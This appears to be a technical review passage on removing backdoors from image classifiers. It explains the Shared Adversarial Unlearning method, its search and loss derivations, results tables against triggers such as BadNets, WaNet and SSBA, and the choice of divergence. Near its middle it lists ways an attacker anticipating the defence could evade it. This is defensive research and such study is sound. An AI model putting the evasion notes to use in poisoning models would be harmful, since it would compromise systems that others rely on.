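Everything so far assumes that the trigger lies in the perturbation set. Wei and colleagues called this assumption "quite mild" in the first version of their paper, from July 2023, because an attacker needs a trigger that people will not notice. The final version omits that remark and reports tests in which the assumption fails.

The standard search changes each pixel value by at most 0.2, so the relevant size of a trigger is the largest change it makes to any pixel value in an image, averaged over the images. The table compares this size with the ASR before and after repair. The SSBA attack uses a neural network to hide a slightly different pattern in each image.

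| Attack and dataset | Average trigger size | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.172 | 89.73% | 1.02% |
| SSBA, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 97.86% | 1.79% |
| BadNets white patch, CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | 95.03% | 1.53% |
| WaNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.348 | 99.49% | 85.75% |
| SSBA, Tiny ImageNet | 0.43 | 97.71% | 0.11% |

The white square is more than three times the largest size the search allows. Wei and colleagues also varied the brightness of the patch, which gave average sizes from 0.31 to 0.67. The proof does not cover any of these repairs, but the ASR after repair was always below 2%. Blended satisfies the assumption because its images are 20% trigger picture and 80% original, so no pixel value can change by more than 0.2. Yet it had the highest remaining ASR of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, at 6.14%.

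The clear failure is against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the trigger's size. I-BAU, which also relies on a limited search, left the same model's ASR at 94.86%, while a method that removes suspicious neurons reduced it to 0.23%. This fits their explanation, since the backdoor was removable and both limited searches missed it.

Trigger size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the method almost completely removed SSBA, which has a larger trigger on the same dataset. The choice of network matters as well. When Wei and colleagues attacked VGG19, a different type of network, with WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, the method cut the ASR from 99.85% to 2.52%. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, reran the method on ResNet-18 and measured an ASR of 3.90%. The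 guarantee does not cover triggers outside the perturbation set, but the repair can still work on them.

### Choosing a different perturbation set

Nothing in the proof requires a limit on each pixel. $S$ can contain any changes, including distortions that shift parts of the image, as long as the trigger is among them. Wei and colleagues tried a set made up only of such spatial distortions, and a mixed set. The mixed set combines the spatial distortions with three kinds of limit on pixel changes: on the largest change, on the sum of the changes, and on the square root of the sum of their squares. For each batch of images, the search picks one of the four at random. These are the results on Tiny ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets:

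| Attack | At most 0.2 per pixel value | Spatial distortions | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.53% (51.52%) | 99.81% (50.68%) | 0.49% (49.32%) |
| SSBA | 0.11% (51.85%) | 79.72% (49.79%) | 0.05% (49.73%) |
| WaNet | 85.75% (54.65%) | 0.70% (50.12%) | 0.15% (51.14%) |

WaNet is itself a spatial distortion, so the spatial set unsurprisingly catches it and misses the white patch. A defender who does not know the attack would do best with the mixed set, which had the lowest ASR for all three attacks. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 to 3.5 percentage points compared with the standard search. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 0.9 to 1.7 points.

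A larger $S$ is more likely to contain the trigger, but it also contains more shared adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor, and the search may find those instead. A perturbation limit of 0.2 is more than six times the 8/255 commonly used for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A smaller set can also work. When Wei and colleagues halved the limit to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the WaNet trigger fell outside the set, but the ASR rose only from 1.02% to 3.12%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.26% to 86.22%.

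### Why the search can work without reaching the trigger

Wei and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can have much the same effect inside the network as a trigger that is too large for the search. They compared a network's internal features for an image with the BadNets patch, a shared adversarial example and an adversarial example that was not shared. The shared example's features were at a distance of 38.75 from those of the patched image, compared with 80.55 for the other example. If training changes how the model responds to the shared example, the change may carry over to the patch.

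This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The comparison covers one attack on one type of network. It omits SSBA, whose removal also needs explaining, and WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where a large distance would have supported the explanation. The result may also partly reflect the predicted classes. A network's later features tend to group images by the class it assigns to them, so two images that it classifies as airplanes will often be close together whether or not the backdoor is involved.

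In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) searched for perturbations that caused any error, without aiming for a particular class. In a model with no backdoor, the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 11% each when there are ten classes. In backdoored models, at least 40% of the perturbed images were classified as the attacker's target class. The pattern appeared with different attacks and datasets.

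Adversarial examples made with a backdoored model were also closer to triggered images in their internal features. Mu and colleagues measured this distance in the last convolutional layer, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For WaNet, the average distance was 48.13 for adversarial examples made with a clean model and 15.85 for those made with the backdoored one. For Blended, it fell from 124.22 to 75.09. They suggest that the search for adversarial examples tends to activate the same neurons as the trigger, because activating those neurons is an easy way to cause a wrong answer.

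They also prove a result for linear classifiers with a fixed additive trigger. The theorem gives a minimum for the share of the perturbation's length that lies along the direction of the trigger. Mu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, but the formula supports a weaker claim. The minimum it guarantees never exceeds

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}} \approx 0.38$$

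This corresponds to an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. That is still much closer than chance, since the share would typically be about 0.02 for a random direction in the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Deep networks are not linear, so for them the argument relies on the measurements.

Progressive Backdoor Erasing, the repair method proposed by Mu and colleagues, fine-tunes the compromised model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, and then on clean images. If the defender has the poisoned training data but no clean set, the method starts from a random sample of that data and adds a third step. This step compares the outputs of the compromised and repaired models on every training image and keeps the images whose outputs differ least, since a large difference suggests a trigger. The three steps then repeat with the cleaner sample. On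 CIFAR-10, the version with a clean set reduced the attack success rate of all five attacks to below 1.4%. The version without one left BadNets at 11.30% and the other four below 1.8%. However, Mu and colleagues chose different perturbation settings for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack could not do.

Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), searched for small perturbations that change the model's prediction on triggered images. The search took more steps than on clean images, and when it succeeded, at least 40% of the triggered images received their true label. A small perturbation can therefore cancel a trigger as well as imitate one. Yin and colleagues used the recovered labels to correct the poisoned training data.

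### Searching in internal representations

If a trigger and a perturbation can look different in pixels but similar inside the network, the defender can search inside the network directly. Iwahana and colleagues do this in the last hidden layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers $z_i$. The final layer computes the score of class $k$ from $z_i$ with a weight vector $w_k$. For each class, the method looks for the shortest vector $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class when added to its representation:

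$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top (z_i + s_k) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every image } i \text{ and every class } j \neq k$$

The formula omits the constant that the final layer adds to each score. Because the final layer is linear, the problem is convex, so a standard solver can replace the few gradient steps and find the exact minimum. For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this reduces 22,500 constraints to nine.

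The lengths of these vectors can also reveal the target class. A backdoor makes that class unusually easy to reach, so its vector should be unusually short. In the CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, the target class's vector was 2.35 standard deviations below the mean length, and the next shortest was 0.44 below. In a model with no backdoor, the shortest vector was 1.48 below. Iwahana and colleagues then fine-tune the model to give the correct label both with and without the target class's vector added.

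On Tiny ImageNet, the internal search reduced the ASR of WaNet to 0.02% with a clean accuracy of 61.37%, compared with 3.90% and 57.43% for Shared Adversarial Unlearning. On CIFAR-10, it left the ASR of BadNets at 10.88%, compared with 1.29% for Shared Adversarial Unlearning, but kept clean accuracy about six points higher.

A search in this layer relies on the trigger shifting the representations of different images in roughly the same way, not on how much it changes the pixels. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) partly supports this assumption. It reports that backdoored models often show a consistent shift in at least one layer, which a defender can subtract while the model is running, but the layer depends on the trigger. Simple patterns can produce a consistent shift in early layers, while more structured ones may do so only in deeper layers. The method of Iwahana and colleagues also assumes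 a single target class. If an attacker uses several, the vectors for those classes may not be short enough to stand out from the rest.

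## Shared Adversarial Unlearning and its use of Jensen–Shannon divergence

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), which Wei and colleagues published in 2023, turns the shared adversarial risk into a training procedure. It lowers the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the outputs of the compromised and repaired models only while searching for shared adversarial examples. The weight update then makes the two models disagree on those examples through a different loss, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the repaired model gives to the compromised model's wrong answer.

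### The algorithm

The repaired model starts as an exact copy of the compromised one. SAU then goes through the clean set in small batches and does the following for each batch:

1. It chooses a starting perturbation for every image.
2. It computes the gradient of the search objective with respect to each pixel value and moves that value by 0.2 in the direction that raises the objective.
3. It cuts any total change larger than 0.2 back to 0.2, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken five steps.
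4. It updates the repaired model's weights once, using both the original and the perturbed images.

The next batch needs a new search because the repaired model has changed. In the main experiments, SAU went through the clean set 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 20 times on Tiny ImageNet.

Let $p(x)$ be the repaired model's output distribution and $q(x)$ the compromised model's. For image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the search looks for

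$$\delta_i = \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \Big[\,0.01\,L_{\text{adv}} - \mathrm{JS}\big(p(x_i+\delta),\, q(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big], \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac12\big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i+\delta) - \log q_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)\big]$$

Let $\tilde y_i$ be the class that the compromised model predicts for the perturbed image. The weight update lowers the average of

$$L_{\text{cl}} + L_{\text{sar}} = -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[\tilde y_i \neq y_i]\,\log\big(1 - p_{\tilde y_i}(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

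The signs are easy to confuse because Wei and colleagues define one of the four terms, $L_{\text{share}}$, as the negative of the divergence and then maximise it.

| Term | Meaning | Weight | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{adv}}$ | Average cross-entropy of the two models on the perturbed image | 0.01 | The search raises it, so both models move away from the correct class |
| $L_{\text{share}} = -\mathrm{JS}$ | Agreement between the two models on the perturbed image | 1 | The search raises it, so the JS divergence falls |
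| $L_{\text{cl}}$ | Cross-entropy of the repaired model on the clean image | 1 | The weight update lowers it, which preserves clean accuracy |
| $L_{\text{sar}}$ | Penalty for giving probability to the compromised model's wrong answer | 1 | The weight update lowers it, so the models come to disagree |

BackdoorBench's *defense.sau*, the documentation of a public implementation, lists zero, random, maximum and minimum as starting points for the perturbation. The implementation also has an optional term for ordinary adversarial training, which is off by default. Some networks have batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics of the data. Wei and colleagues keep these statistics fixed during the repair. Clean and heavily perturbed images have different statistics, and estimating them from a small set that mixes the two can damage the model.

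### What the search objective rewards

The table gives the search objective for four versions of a dog picture that the search might reach partway through a repair. The classes are airplane, dog and truck, in that order.

| Result | Compromised output | Repaired output | $0.01\,L_{\text{adv}}$ | JS | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
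| Same wrong class | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.80, 0.12, 0.08) | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Different wrong classes | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.05, 0.85) | 0.030 | 0.399 | −0.369 |
| Only the repaired model correct | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.016 | 0.463 | −0.447 |

The shared mistake has the highest value, as intended. The JS term alone would not achieve this, because it is best when the models agree on the correct answer. The small cross-entropy term steers the search towards mistakes. But if its weight were 1 instead of 0.01, the picture with two different wrong answers would score 2.60 and the shared mistake 2.55, so the search would favour a mistake that gives little information about the backdoor.

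The low weight also has a drawback, because a shared mistake scores higher on the objective than a shared correct answer only if the JS divergence is below $0.01\,L_{\text{adv}}$, which is 0.026 in this example. Once the repaired model has become less confident in "airplane" than the compromised model, the divergence can exceed that limit even though both still predict "airplane". The unperturbed picture then scores higher. In practice the search takes only five large steps and need not find the maximum, so the limit is only a rough guide to where the search will stop.

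The JS term has no effect on the first batch because the two models are identical, which makes their divergence and its gradient zero on every image. The search is then an ordinary adversarial attack on a single network, and every mistake it finds is shared by both models. The weight of 0.01 does not slow this attack, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient. The divergence starts to matter once the two models' weights differ.

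### One image through a full round

Suppose the search starts from the unperturbed dog picture, in which one pixel value is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. If its gradient is 0.003, the first step raises it to 0.70. If the gradient is positive again, the second step would raise it to 0.90, but SAU cuts it back to 0.70. If the gradient has turned negative, the second step returns it to 0.50. With this start, each pixel value can therefore change only by −0.2, 0 or 0.2, unless it reaches 0 or 1 first.

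Wei and colleagues chose this large step to speed up the search. Halving it raised the average ASR after repair on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 2.51% to 2.68%.

Suppose that the five steps end at the shared mistake in the table. The compromised model predicts "airplane", which is wrong, so $\tilde y$ is "airplane" and the penalty applies. The repaired model gives that class a probability of 0.80, so

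$$L_{\text{sar}} = -\log(1 - 0.80) = 1.61, \qquad L_{\text{cl}} = -\log 0.96 = 0.04$$

Almost all of the loss comes from the perturbed picture. To see what the update does with it, consider the derivatives with respect to the repaired model's scores $z_k$. Write $a$ for the class $\tilde y$. For softmax outputs, $\partial p_a/\partial z_a = p_a(1-p_a)$ and $\partial p_a/\partial z_k = -p_a p_k$ for every other class $k$. Therefore

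$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sar}}}{\partial z_a} = \frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{1-p_a} = p_a, \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{sar}}}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{p_a\,p_k}{1-p_a} \quad (k \neq a)$$

The derivatives for airplane, dog and truck are 0.80, −0.48 and −0.32. Gradient descent moves against them, so it lowers the airplane score and raises the other two. If SAU could change the scores directly and subtracted the full derivatives, the output would go from (0.80, 0.12, 0.08) to (0.54, 0.29, 0.17). A second such step would give (0.34, 0.44, 0.22), changing the label to "dog". The real update changes weights that affect every image, and each change is usually small, so the same shift may take many batches.

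Over those two steps, the JS divergence from the compromised model's output rises from 0.01 to 0.18, although the update contains no divergence term. The search objective for this version of the picture falls to −0.17. This lower value favors a different perturbation in the next search, perhaps one for which both models still predict "airplane".

### Why this loss suits the task

The derivative on the shared wrong class equals the probability that the repaired model still assigns to that class. It is therefore largest at the start, when the two models share every mistake, and shrinks as they come to disagree. This property follows from the formula, but Wei and colleagues do not give it as their reason for choosing the loss.

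One alternative would be to raise the cross-entropy for the shared wrong class, which means lowering $\log p_a$. The derivative of $\log p_a$ with respect to that class's score is $1 - p_a$, which would be only 0.01 when the repaired model is 99% confident in the wrong answer and would approach 1 as that confidence fell toward zero. Raising the JS divergence directly would have a similar problem at the start, because its gradient is exactly zero when the two models are identical.

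The loss also has little or no effect when the two models do not share a mistake. If the compromised model is correct on the perturbed image, the indicator sets the penalty to zero, even if the repaired model is wrong. If the repaired model already confidently predicts another class, $p_a$ is small and so is the gradient. The search therefore does not have to return a shared adversarial example every time, since an unsuccessful search mostly just wastes a step.

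The penalty must use the class that the compromised model predicts. In their survey, Dunnett and colleagues restate SAU using the repaired model's prediction instead. The two versions are the same for shared adversarial examples, but the survey's version would also penalise the repaired model's other mistakes, which weakens the link to the backdoor.

If the repaired model predicts class $a$ among $K$ classes, it must give that class a probability of at least $1/K$, so the loss is at least $-\log(1-1/K)$. A loss below this threshold therefore means that the labels differ. The threshold is 0.105 for ten classes, but only 0.005 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

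The loss distributes the upward push among the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities, regardless of which class is correct. In the example, dog receives 60% of the push and truck 40%, because dog already had the higher probability. If truck had been more probable, it would have gained more, and the picture might have ended up with a new wrong label. Only the clean-image term and whatever the model has learned about dogs favour the correct class.

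### Results of the 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested SAU on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, using two networks, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19. By default, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data and the defender had a clean set 5% as large as the training set. The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. Fine-pruning, ANP and EP remove suspicious neurons. NAD trains the model to match the internal activations of a fine-tuned copy.

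| Method | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Clean accuracy | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.91% | 99.92% | 91.04% | 2.94% |
| SAU | 2.51% | 6.14% | 90.41% | 79.69% |
| I-BAU | 15.32% | 63.36% | 88.87% | 65.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 29.96% | 99.92% | 90.57% | 63.06% |
| ANP | 32.84% | 84.88% | 90.69% | 58.75% |
| EP | 34.26% | 86.64% | 89.90% | 53.26% |
| NAD | 37.20% | 97.69% | 91.81% | 55.32% |
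| Fine-pruning | 52.31% | 99.26% | 91.75% | 27.66% |

SAU was more consistent across attacks than the other methods. It had the lowest ASR on only two of the seven attacks, Blended and WaNet, but every other method left at least one attack with an ASR above 60%. This consistency matters to a defender who does not know which attack to expect.

SAU usually lowered accuracy by more than its average of 0.63 percentage points. That average includes a gain of 4.08 points on SIG, an attack that adds a wave pattern to images of the target class without changing their labels. SIG had damaged the model's accuracy, and NAD and fine-pruning recovered more of it than SAU did. For BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the low-frequency attack, SAU lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 2.9 points.

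On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 99.06% to 14.62% and clean accuracy from 56.28% to 52.51%. Nearly all of the remaining ASR came from the failure against WaNet, as the other five attacks each had an ASR below 1%. On GTSRB, again with PreAct-ResNet18, the ASR fell from 90.89% to 0.71% and accuracy dropped by half a point.

The missing preference for the correct class may explain some results on VGG19. On CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets on this network to 0.08%, with a clean accuracy of 86.71%. However, the repaired model labelled only 32.77% of the patched images correctly, although its errors were almost never the attacker's target class. On PreAct-ResNet18, the repaired model labelled 88.81% of patched images correctly after the same attack, so the outcome depends heavily on the network.

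Wei and colleagues also tested SAU with half of the training data poisoned, and the ASR after repair was 2.31% for BadNets and 4.63% for Blended. In another experiment, they planted two backdoors with different target classes in each model. SAU reduced the average success rate from 93.30% to 2.40% for one backdoor and from 95.08% to 0.57% for the other. Against attacks in which the trigger moves each image to the next class in the list, so that every class is a target, it reduced the average from 84.54% to 1.56%. These results are in line with the theory, which does not require a single trigger or target.

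SAU took an average of 44 seconds on one graphics card to bring the CIFAR-10 models below an ASR of 5% with a clean accuracy above 85%. On Tiny ImageNet, it took about four and a half minutes to reach the same ASR with a clean accuracy above 45%. The Tiny ImageNet figure includes the full running time for models that never reached these thresholds.

SAU's results were less impressive but still broadly favourable in a later benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, which tested 16 repair methods in 288 attack scenarios with only 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. SAU and FT-SAM, the sharpness-aware method of Zhu and colleagues, were the only fine-tuning methods that improved on plain fine-tuning overall. SAU's results varied less between network types than those of the other leading methods. It was weaker against SSBA and WaNet, did worse on datasets with more classes, and reduced clean accuracy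 more than plain fine-tuning did. Both SAU and FT-SAM often failed to restore the correct labels of triggered images.

### How much clean data the method needs

The retention term can protect only what the clean set represents. Wei and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 clean set from 2,500 images to 10, one per class. Each cell gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Clean images | BadNets | Blended | Low-frequency attack |
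|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.53% (89.31%) | 6.14% (90.96%) | 4.18% (90.32%) |
| 1,000 | 1.31% (89.24%) | 2.53% (88.82%) | 6.79% (88.00%) |
| 500 | 2.17% (83.04%) | 5.41% (87.71%) | 2.84% (88.69%) |
| 50 | 1.41% (67.86%) | 11.62% (73.95%) | 0.30% (66.69%) |
| 10 | 14.38% (51.43%) | 0.00% (43.54%) | 12.62% (54.95%) |

With fewer images, accuracy falls well before the ASR rises. With 50 images, the backdoor was still mostly inactive, but the models had lost about 20 points of accuracy or more. The ASR for Blended was 0.00% with ten images, but this was not a successful repair because the model mislabelled more than half of the clean images. A defender can at least detect this loss of accuracy by testing the repaired model on held-out clean images.

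The clean images need not come from the original dataset. In a test with the BadNets patch, Wei and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 images with synthetic ones from CIFAR-5m, which has a similar but not identical distribution. SAU reached an ASR of 1.01% and an accuracy of 88.32%, about one point below its accuracy with real images. NAD's accuracy fell by almost five points in the same comparison.

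### An attacker who anticipates the defence

SAU depends on finding adversarial examples, so an attacker who expects it could make the compromised model resistant to them. Wei and colleagues simulated this by adversarially training models on the poisoned dataset. The resulting models still had working backdoors, with an average ASR of 96.52% over BadNets, Input-Aware and SIG. SAU reduced the average ASR to 2.44%, and average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 77.75% to 78.30%.

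This test is weaker than it may appear because the attacker trained against changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, or about 0.03, while SAU searches up to 0.2. A model that resists the smaller changes may still have many adversarial examples within the larger limit. An attacker who knew the defence in detail could train against the larger limit, choose a trigger outside the perturbation set, or include SAU's own objective in the poisoning process. Wei and colleagues did not test any of these adaptations. They also took no measurements after the repair ended, so their results do not cover later attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

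The attacker's precaution made the models less accurate. Without adversarial training, the same three attacks produced models with an average accuracy of 88.82%, about 11 points higher. A buyer who compares models on clean images might reject the adversarially trained ones.

### What the ablation isolates

An ablation removes or replaces parts of a method to find out which ones matter. Wei and colleagues took SAU's search and its weight update and swapped each for its counterpart in ordinary adversarial training. The ordinary search raises only the repaired model's cross-entropy, without consulting the compromised model. The ordinary update trains the repaired model to give the correct label on the perturbed images. They ran each combination five times on Tiny ImageNet, with these average ASRs and, in brackets, clean accuracies:

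| Search | Weight update | BadNets | Blended | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | SAU | 0.27% (50.60%) | 1.02% (51.47%) | 0.72% (51.31%) |
| SAU | Ordinary | 0.30% (37.21%) | 1.77% (38.35%) | 0.17% (36.68%) |
| Ordinary | SAU | 28.57% (53.05%) | 69.22% (53.16%) | 68.65% (52.57%) |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2.48% (46.66%) | 38.03% (46.39%) | 13.68% (46.69%) |

Replacing the search raised the ASR from about 1% or less to between 29% and 69%. Replacing the weight update left the ASR low but lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 15 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that the search is the key to removing the backdoor, while the update limits the loss of accuracy.

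The two parts also depend on each other. SAU's update with an ordinary search did worse on every attack than ordinary adversarial training, which pairs that search with an ordinary update. The gradient derived above suggests why. A search that attacks only the repaired model can end on an image that the compromised model classifies correctly, for which the penalty is zero. It can also end on an image that the two models misclassify differently. In the earlier example of this kind, the repaired model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.10, so the derivative on that class was only 0.10. The ordinary update would correct the repaired model's mistake in either case, whether or not it was related to the backdoor.

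The ordinary update lowers accuracy partly because it trains the model to give the correct label on heavily distorted images. Wei and colleagues point out that learning too many adversarial examples is known to reduce clean accuracy. SAU's update only trains the model to avoid the shared wrong label. This difference does not explain why accuracy fell another 8 to 10 points when they combined the ordinary update with SAU's search instead of the ordinary search.

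The ablation does not isolate the contribution of the JS divergence. Unlike the ordinary search, SAU's search includes the compromised model's cross-entropy and lowers the divergence between the models. The experiment replaced both at once. Attacking the two models together might find many shared mistakes without any divergence term, especially early in the repair, when the models are still similar. A direct test would set the weight of the JS term to zero and change nothing else.

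Wei and colleagues cite a source for JS but give no reason for preferring it. In their additional experiments, they vary the network, the poisoning rate, the clean set and the shape of the perturbation set, but not the divergence or the four loss weights. Dunnett and colleagues list SAU among the methods published without an analysis of such settings. The good results therefore support the procedure as a whole, but they do not show whether KL divergence, total variation or a simple cross-entropy towards the compromised model's predicted class would have worked as well in the search.

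## What makes a divergence suitable to maximise

SAU updates the repaired model's weights using a loss that contains no divergence. The simplest alternative is to train the repaired model to increase the divergence between its output and the compromised model's on inputs the defender knows are poisoned. How well this works depends largely on the divergence's gradient, both when the two models are identical and after training has made them differ.

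For one input, let $q$ be the compromised model's fixed output distribution and $p$ the repaired model's, computed from its scores $z$ by the softmax function. Write $r_k = p_k/q_k$. The derivative of $D_f(P \parallel Q)$ with respect to $p_j$ is $f'(r_j)$, and the softmax derivatives from the analysis of SAU turn this into

$$\frac{\partial D_f}{\partial z_k} = p_k\left[f'(r_k) - \sum_j p_j\, f'(r_j)\right]$$

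### The start: zero gradient and a small curvature

The repaired model begins as a copy, so every ratio $r_k$ equals 1 and the divergence is at its minimum, where training would normally stop. For every divergence whose $f$ has a derivative at 1, the values $f'(r_k)$ are then all the same and the bracket is zero. This includes KL in both orders, Jensen–Shannon (JS) and chi-squared. Total variation is an exception because its $f$ has a corner at 1.

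Close to this point, the second derivative of $f$ determines how fast the divergence grows. If the repaired model's scores differ from the compromised model's by small amounts $\delta_k$, then

$$D_f(P \parallel Q) \;\approx\; \frac{f''(1)}{2}\sum_k \frac{(p_k-q_k)^2}{q_k} \;\approx\; \frac{f''(1)}{2}\sum_k q_k\,(\delta_k - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_j q_j\,\delta_j$$

The first sum is the chi-squared divergence. *On f-Divergences* (2018) proves that the ratio of $D_f$ to chi-squared tends to $f''(1)/2$ as the two distributions approach each other. For KL with the repaired model first, $f(t) = t\log t$ and $f''(t) = 1/t$, so $f''(1) = 1$. For KL in the other order, $f(t) = -\log t$ and $f''(t) = 1/t^2$, so $f''(1)$ is also 1. For JS, $f''(t) = 1/(2t(1+t))$, so $f''(1) = 1/4$, and for chi-squared $f''(1) = 2$.

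Suppose the compromised model gives airplane, dog and truck the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and the repaired model has moved one percentage point from airplane to dog. JS is then 0.00024, KL is 0.0010 and chi-squared is 0.0021, close to the predicted proportions of 1 to 4 to 8. In the earlier example, where the outputs were far apart, the proportions were about 1 to 6 to 30.

Karimian and colleagues use the curvature to explain why JS might give more stable training. Their objective combines a retention term with the negative of the divergence on the forget set. At the compromised model, its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights is

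$$\gamma H_R + \alpha\, c_R\, I_R - \rho\, c_F\, I_F$$

Here $H_R$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss on retained data. $I_R$ and $I_F$ measure how strongly the outputs on retained and forget data respond to changes in the weights. The constants $c_R$ and $c_F$ are the values of $f''(1)$ for the divergences used on each set, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are loss weights, and $\rho$ is the step size for raising the divergence divided by the step size for retention. Without the retention terms, the objective curves downwards in every direction that affects outputs on the forget set, so a small movement away from the compromised model tends to grow. The retention terms curve upwards and can outweigh this downward curvature, more easily with JS because its $c_F$ is a quarter of KL's and an eighth of chi-squared's.

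The calculation is correct, but it is a weak reason to choose JS. Multiplying JS by 4 gives it the same curvature as KL, and making $\rho$ four times as large has the same effect. In *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, Shannon (2020) recommends scaling each divergence so that $f''(1) = 1$ before comparing them. They then agree for nearby distributions and differ only further away. The factor of 4 may not have affected Karimian and colleagues' results. Their clients train with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If they also use Adam while raising the divergence, a constant factor almost cancels out.

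The stability condition can also keep training from removing the backdoor, a consequence that Karimian and colleagues do not discuss. If the objective curves upwards in every direction at the compromised model, there is a minimum close to that model, and small gradient steps will settle there with the backdoor largely intact. To move away, training needs at least one direction in which the forget term outweighs the retain term. Ideally, moving in that direction would change the outputs on triggered images a great deal and those on retained images hardly at all. Whether such a direction exists depends on the network and the data, not on the choice of $f$.

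### What gets training moving

Two identical models give identical outputs on every input, so perturbing the images cannot make their outputs differ. One model's weights, or the way it runs, must change first.

Karimian and colleagues rely partly on running the compromised model in evaluation mode and the repaired one in training mode. Batch normalisation uses stored statistics in evaluation mode and the current batch's statistics in training mode, so two models with the same weights can give slightly different outputs. This cannot fully explain how the divergence starts to rise, because their Fashion-MNIST network uses layer normalisation, which works the same way in both modes. Unless that network has another mode-dependent part, such as dropout, the first attempt to raise the divergence leaves it unchanged.

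The retention step that follows can create the difference, but only through its cross-entropy loss, because a retention term that minimises a divergence from the compromised model also starts with a zero gradient. Singh and colleagues point this out for their own method. The cross-entropy gradient is usually small too, as in plain fine-tuning.

Even after the two models begin to differ, the gradient is small on images where the compromised model is confident. With two classes, the derivative near the start is about $f''(1)\,q(1-q)$ times the change in the gap between the two class scores, where $q$ is the compromised model's probability for the target class. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when $q = 0.5$ and 0.0099 when $q = 0.99$, so the method starts slowly when the backdoor is strong.

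The repaired model's first departure from the compromised model also determines which way training pushes it. Suppose the compromised model gives "airplane" 0.90 and "dog" 0.10. If the first change lowers the repaired model's probability of "airplane" to 0.89, raising the divergence lowers it further, as intended. If the first change raises it to 0.91, the same objective makes the model still more certain of the attacker's answer. In that direction, JS can reach only 0.04 and KL with the repaired model first only 0.11, compared with 0.53 and 2.30 in the useful direction. A low plateau in either measure can therefore reveal the error. KL with the compromised model first has no such plateau because it grows without limit in both directions. With two classes, the model cannot switch direction without passing through zero divergence again.

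In practice, the model uses most of the same weights for all triggered and retained images, so other parts of training can move it past this obstacle. Defenders still have reason to check the predicted labels early in training, as well as whether the divergence is rising.

### How the gradients change as the models separate

Substituting each $f$ into the general formula gives the derivatives below, with $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$.

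| Divergence | $f'(t)$ | Derivative with respect to $z_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel P)$, compromised model first | $-1/t$ | $p_k - q_k$ |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$, repaired model first | $\log t + 1$ | $p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)\right]$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\frac{2t}{1+t}$ | $\tfrac12\,p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{m_k} - \mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M)\right]$ |
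| Chi-squared | $2(t-1)$ | $2\,p_k\left[\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \sum_j \frac{p_j^2}{q_j}\right]$ |

The next table applies these formulas to a two-class case in which the compromised model gives the target class a probability of 0.99. Each entry is the size of the divergence's derivative with respect to the target class's score. In every case, raising the divergence lowers that score and raises the other class's score by the same amount. The attack fails once the repaired model gives the target class a probability below 0.5.

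| Repaired model's probability for the target class | $\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel P)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ | JS | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.029 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 0.134 | 24.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.107 | 16.2 |
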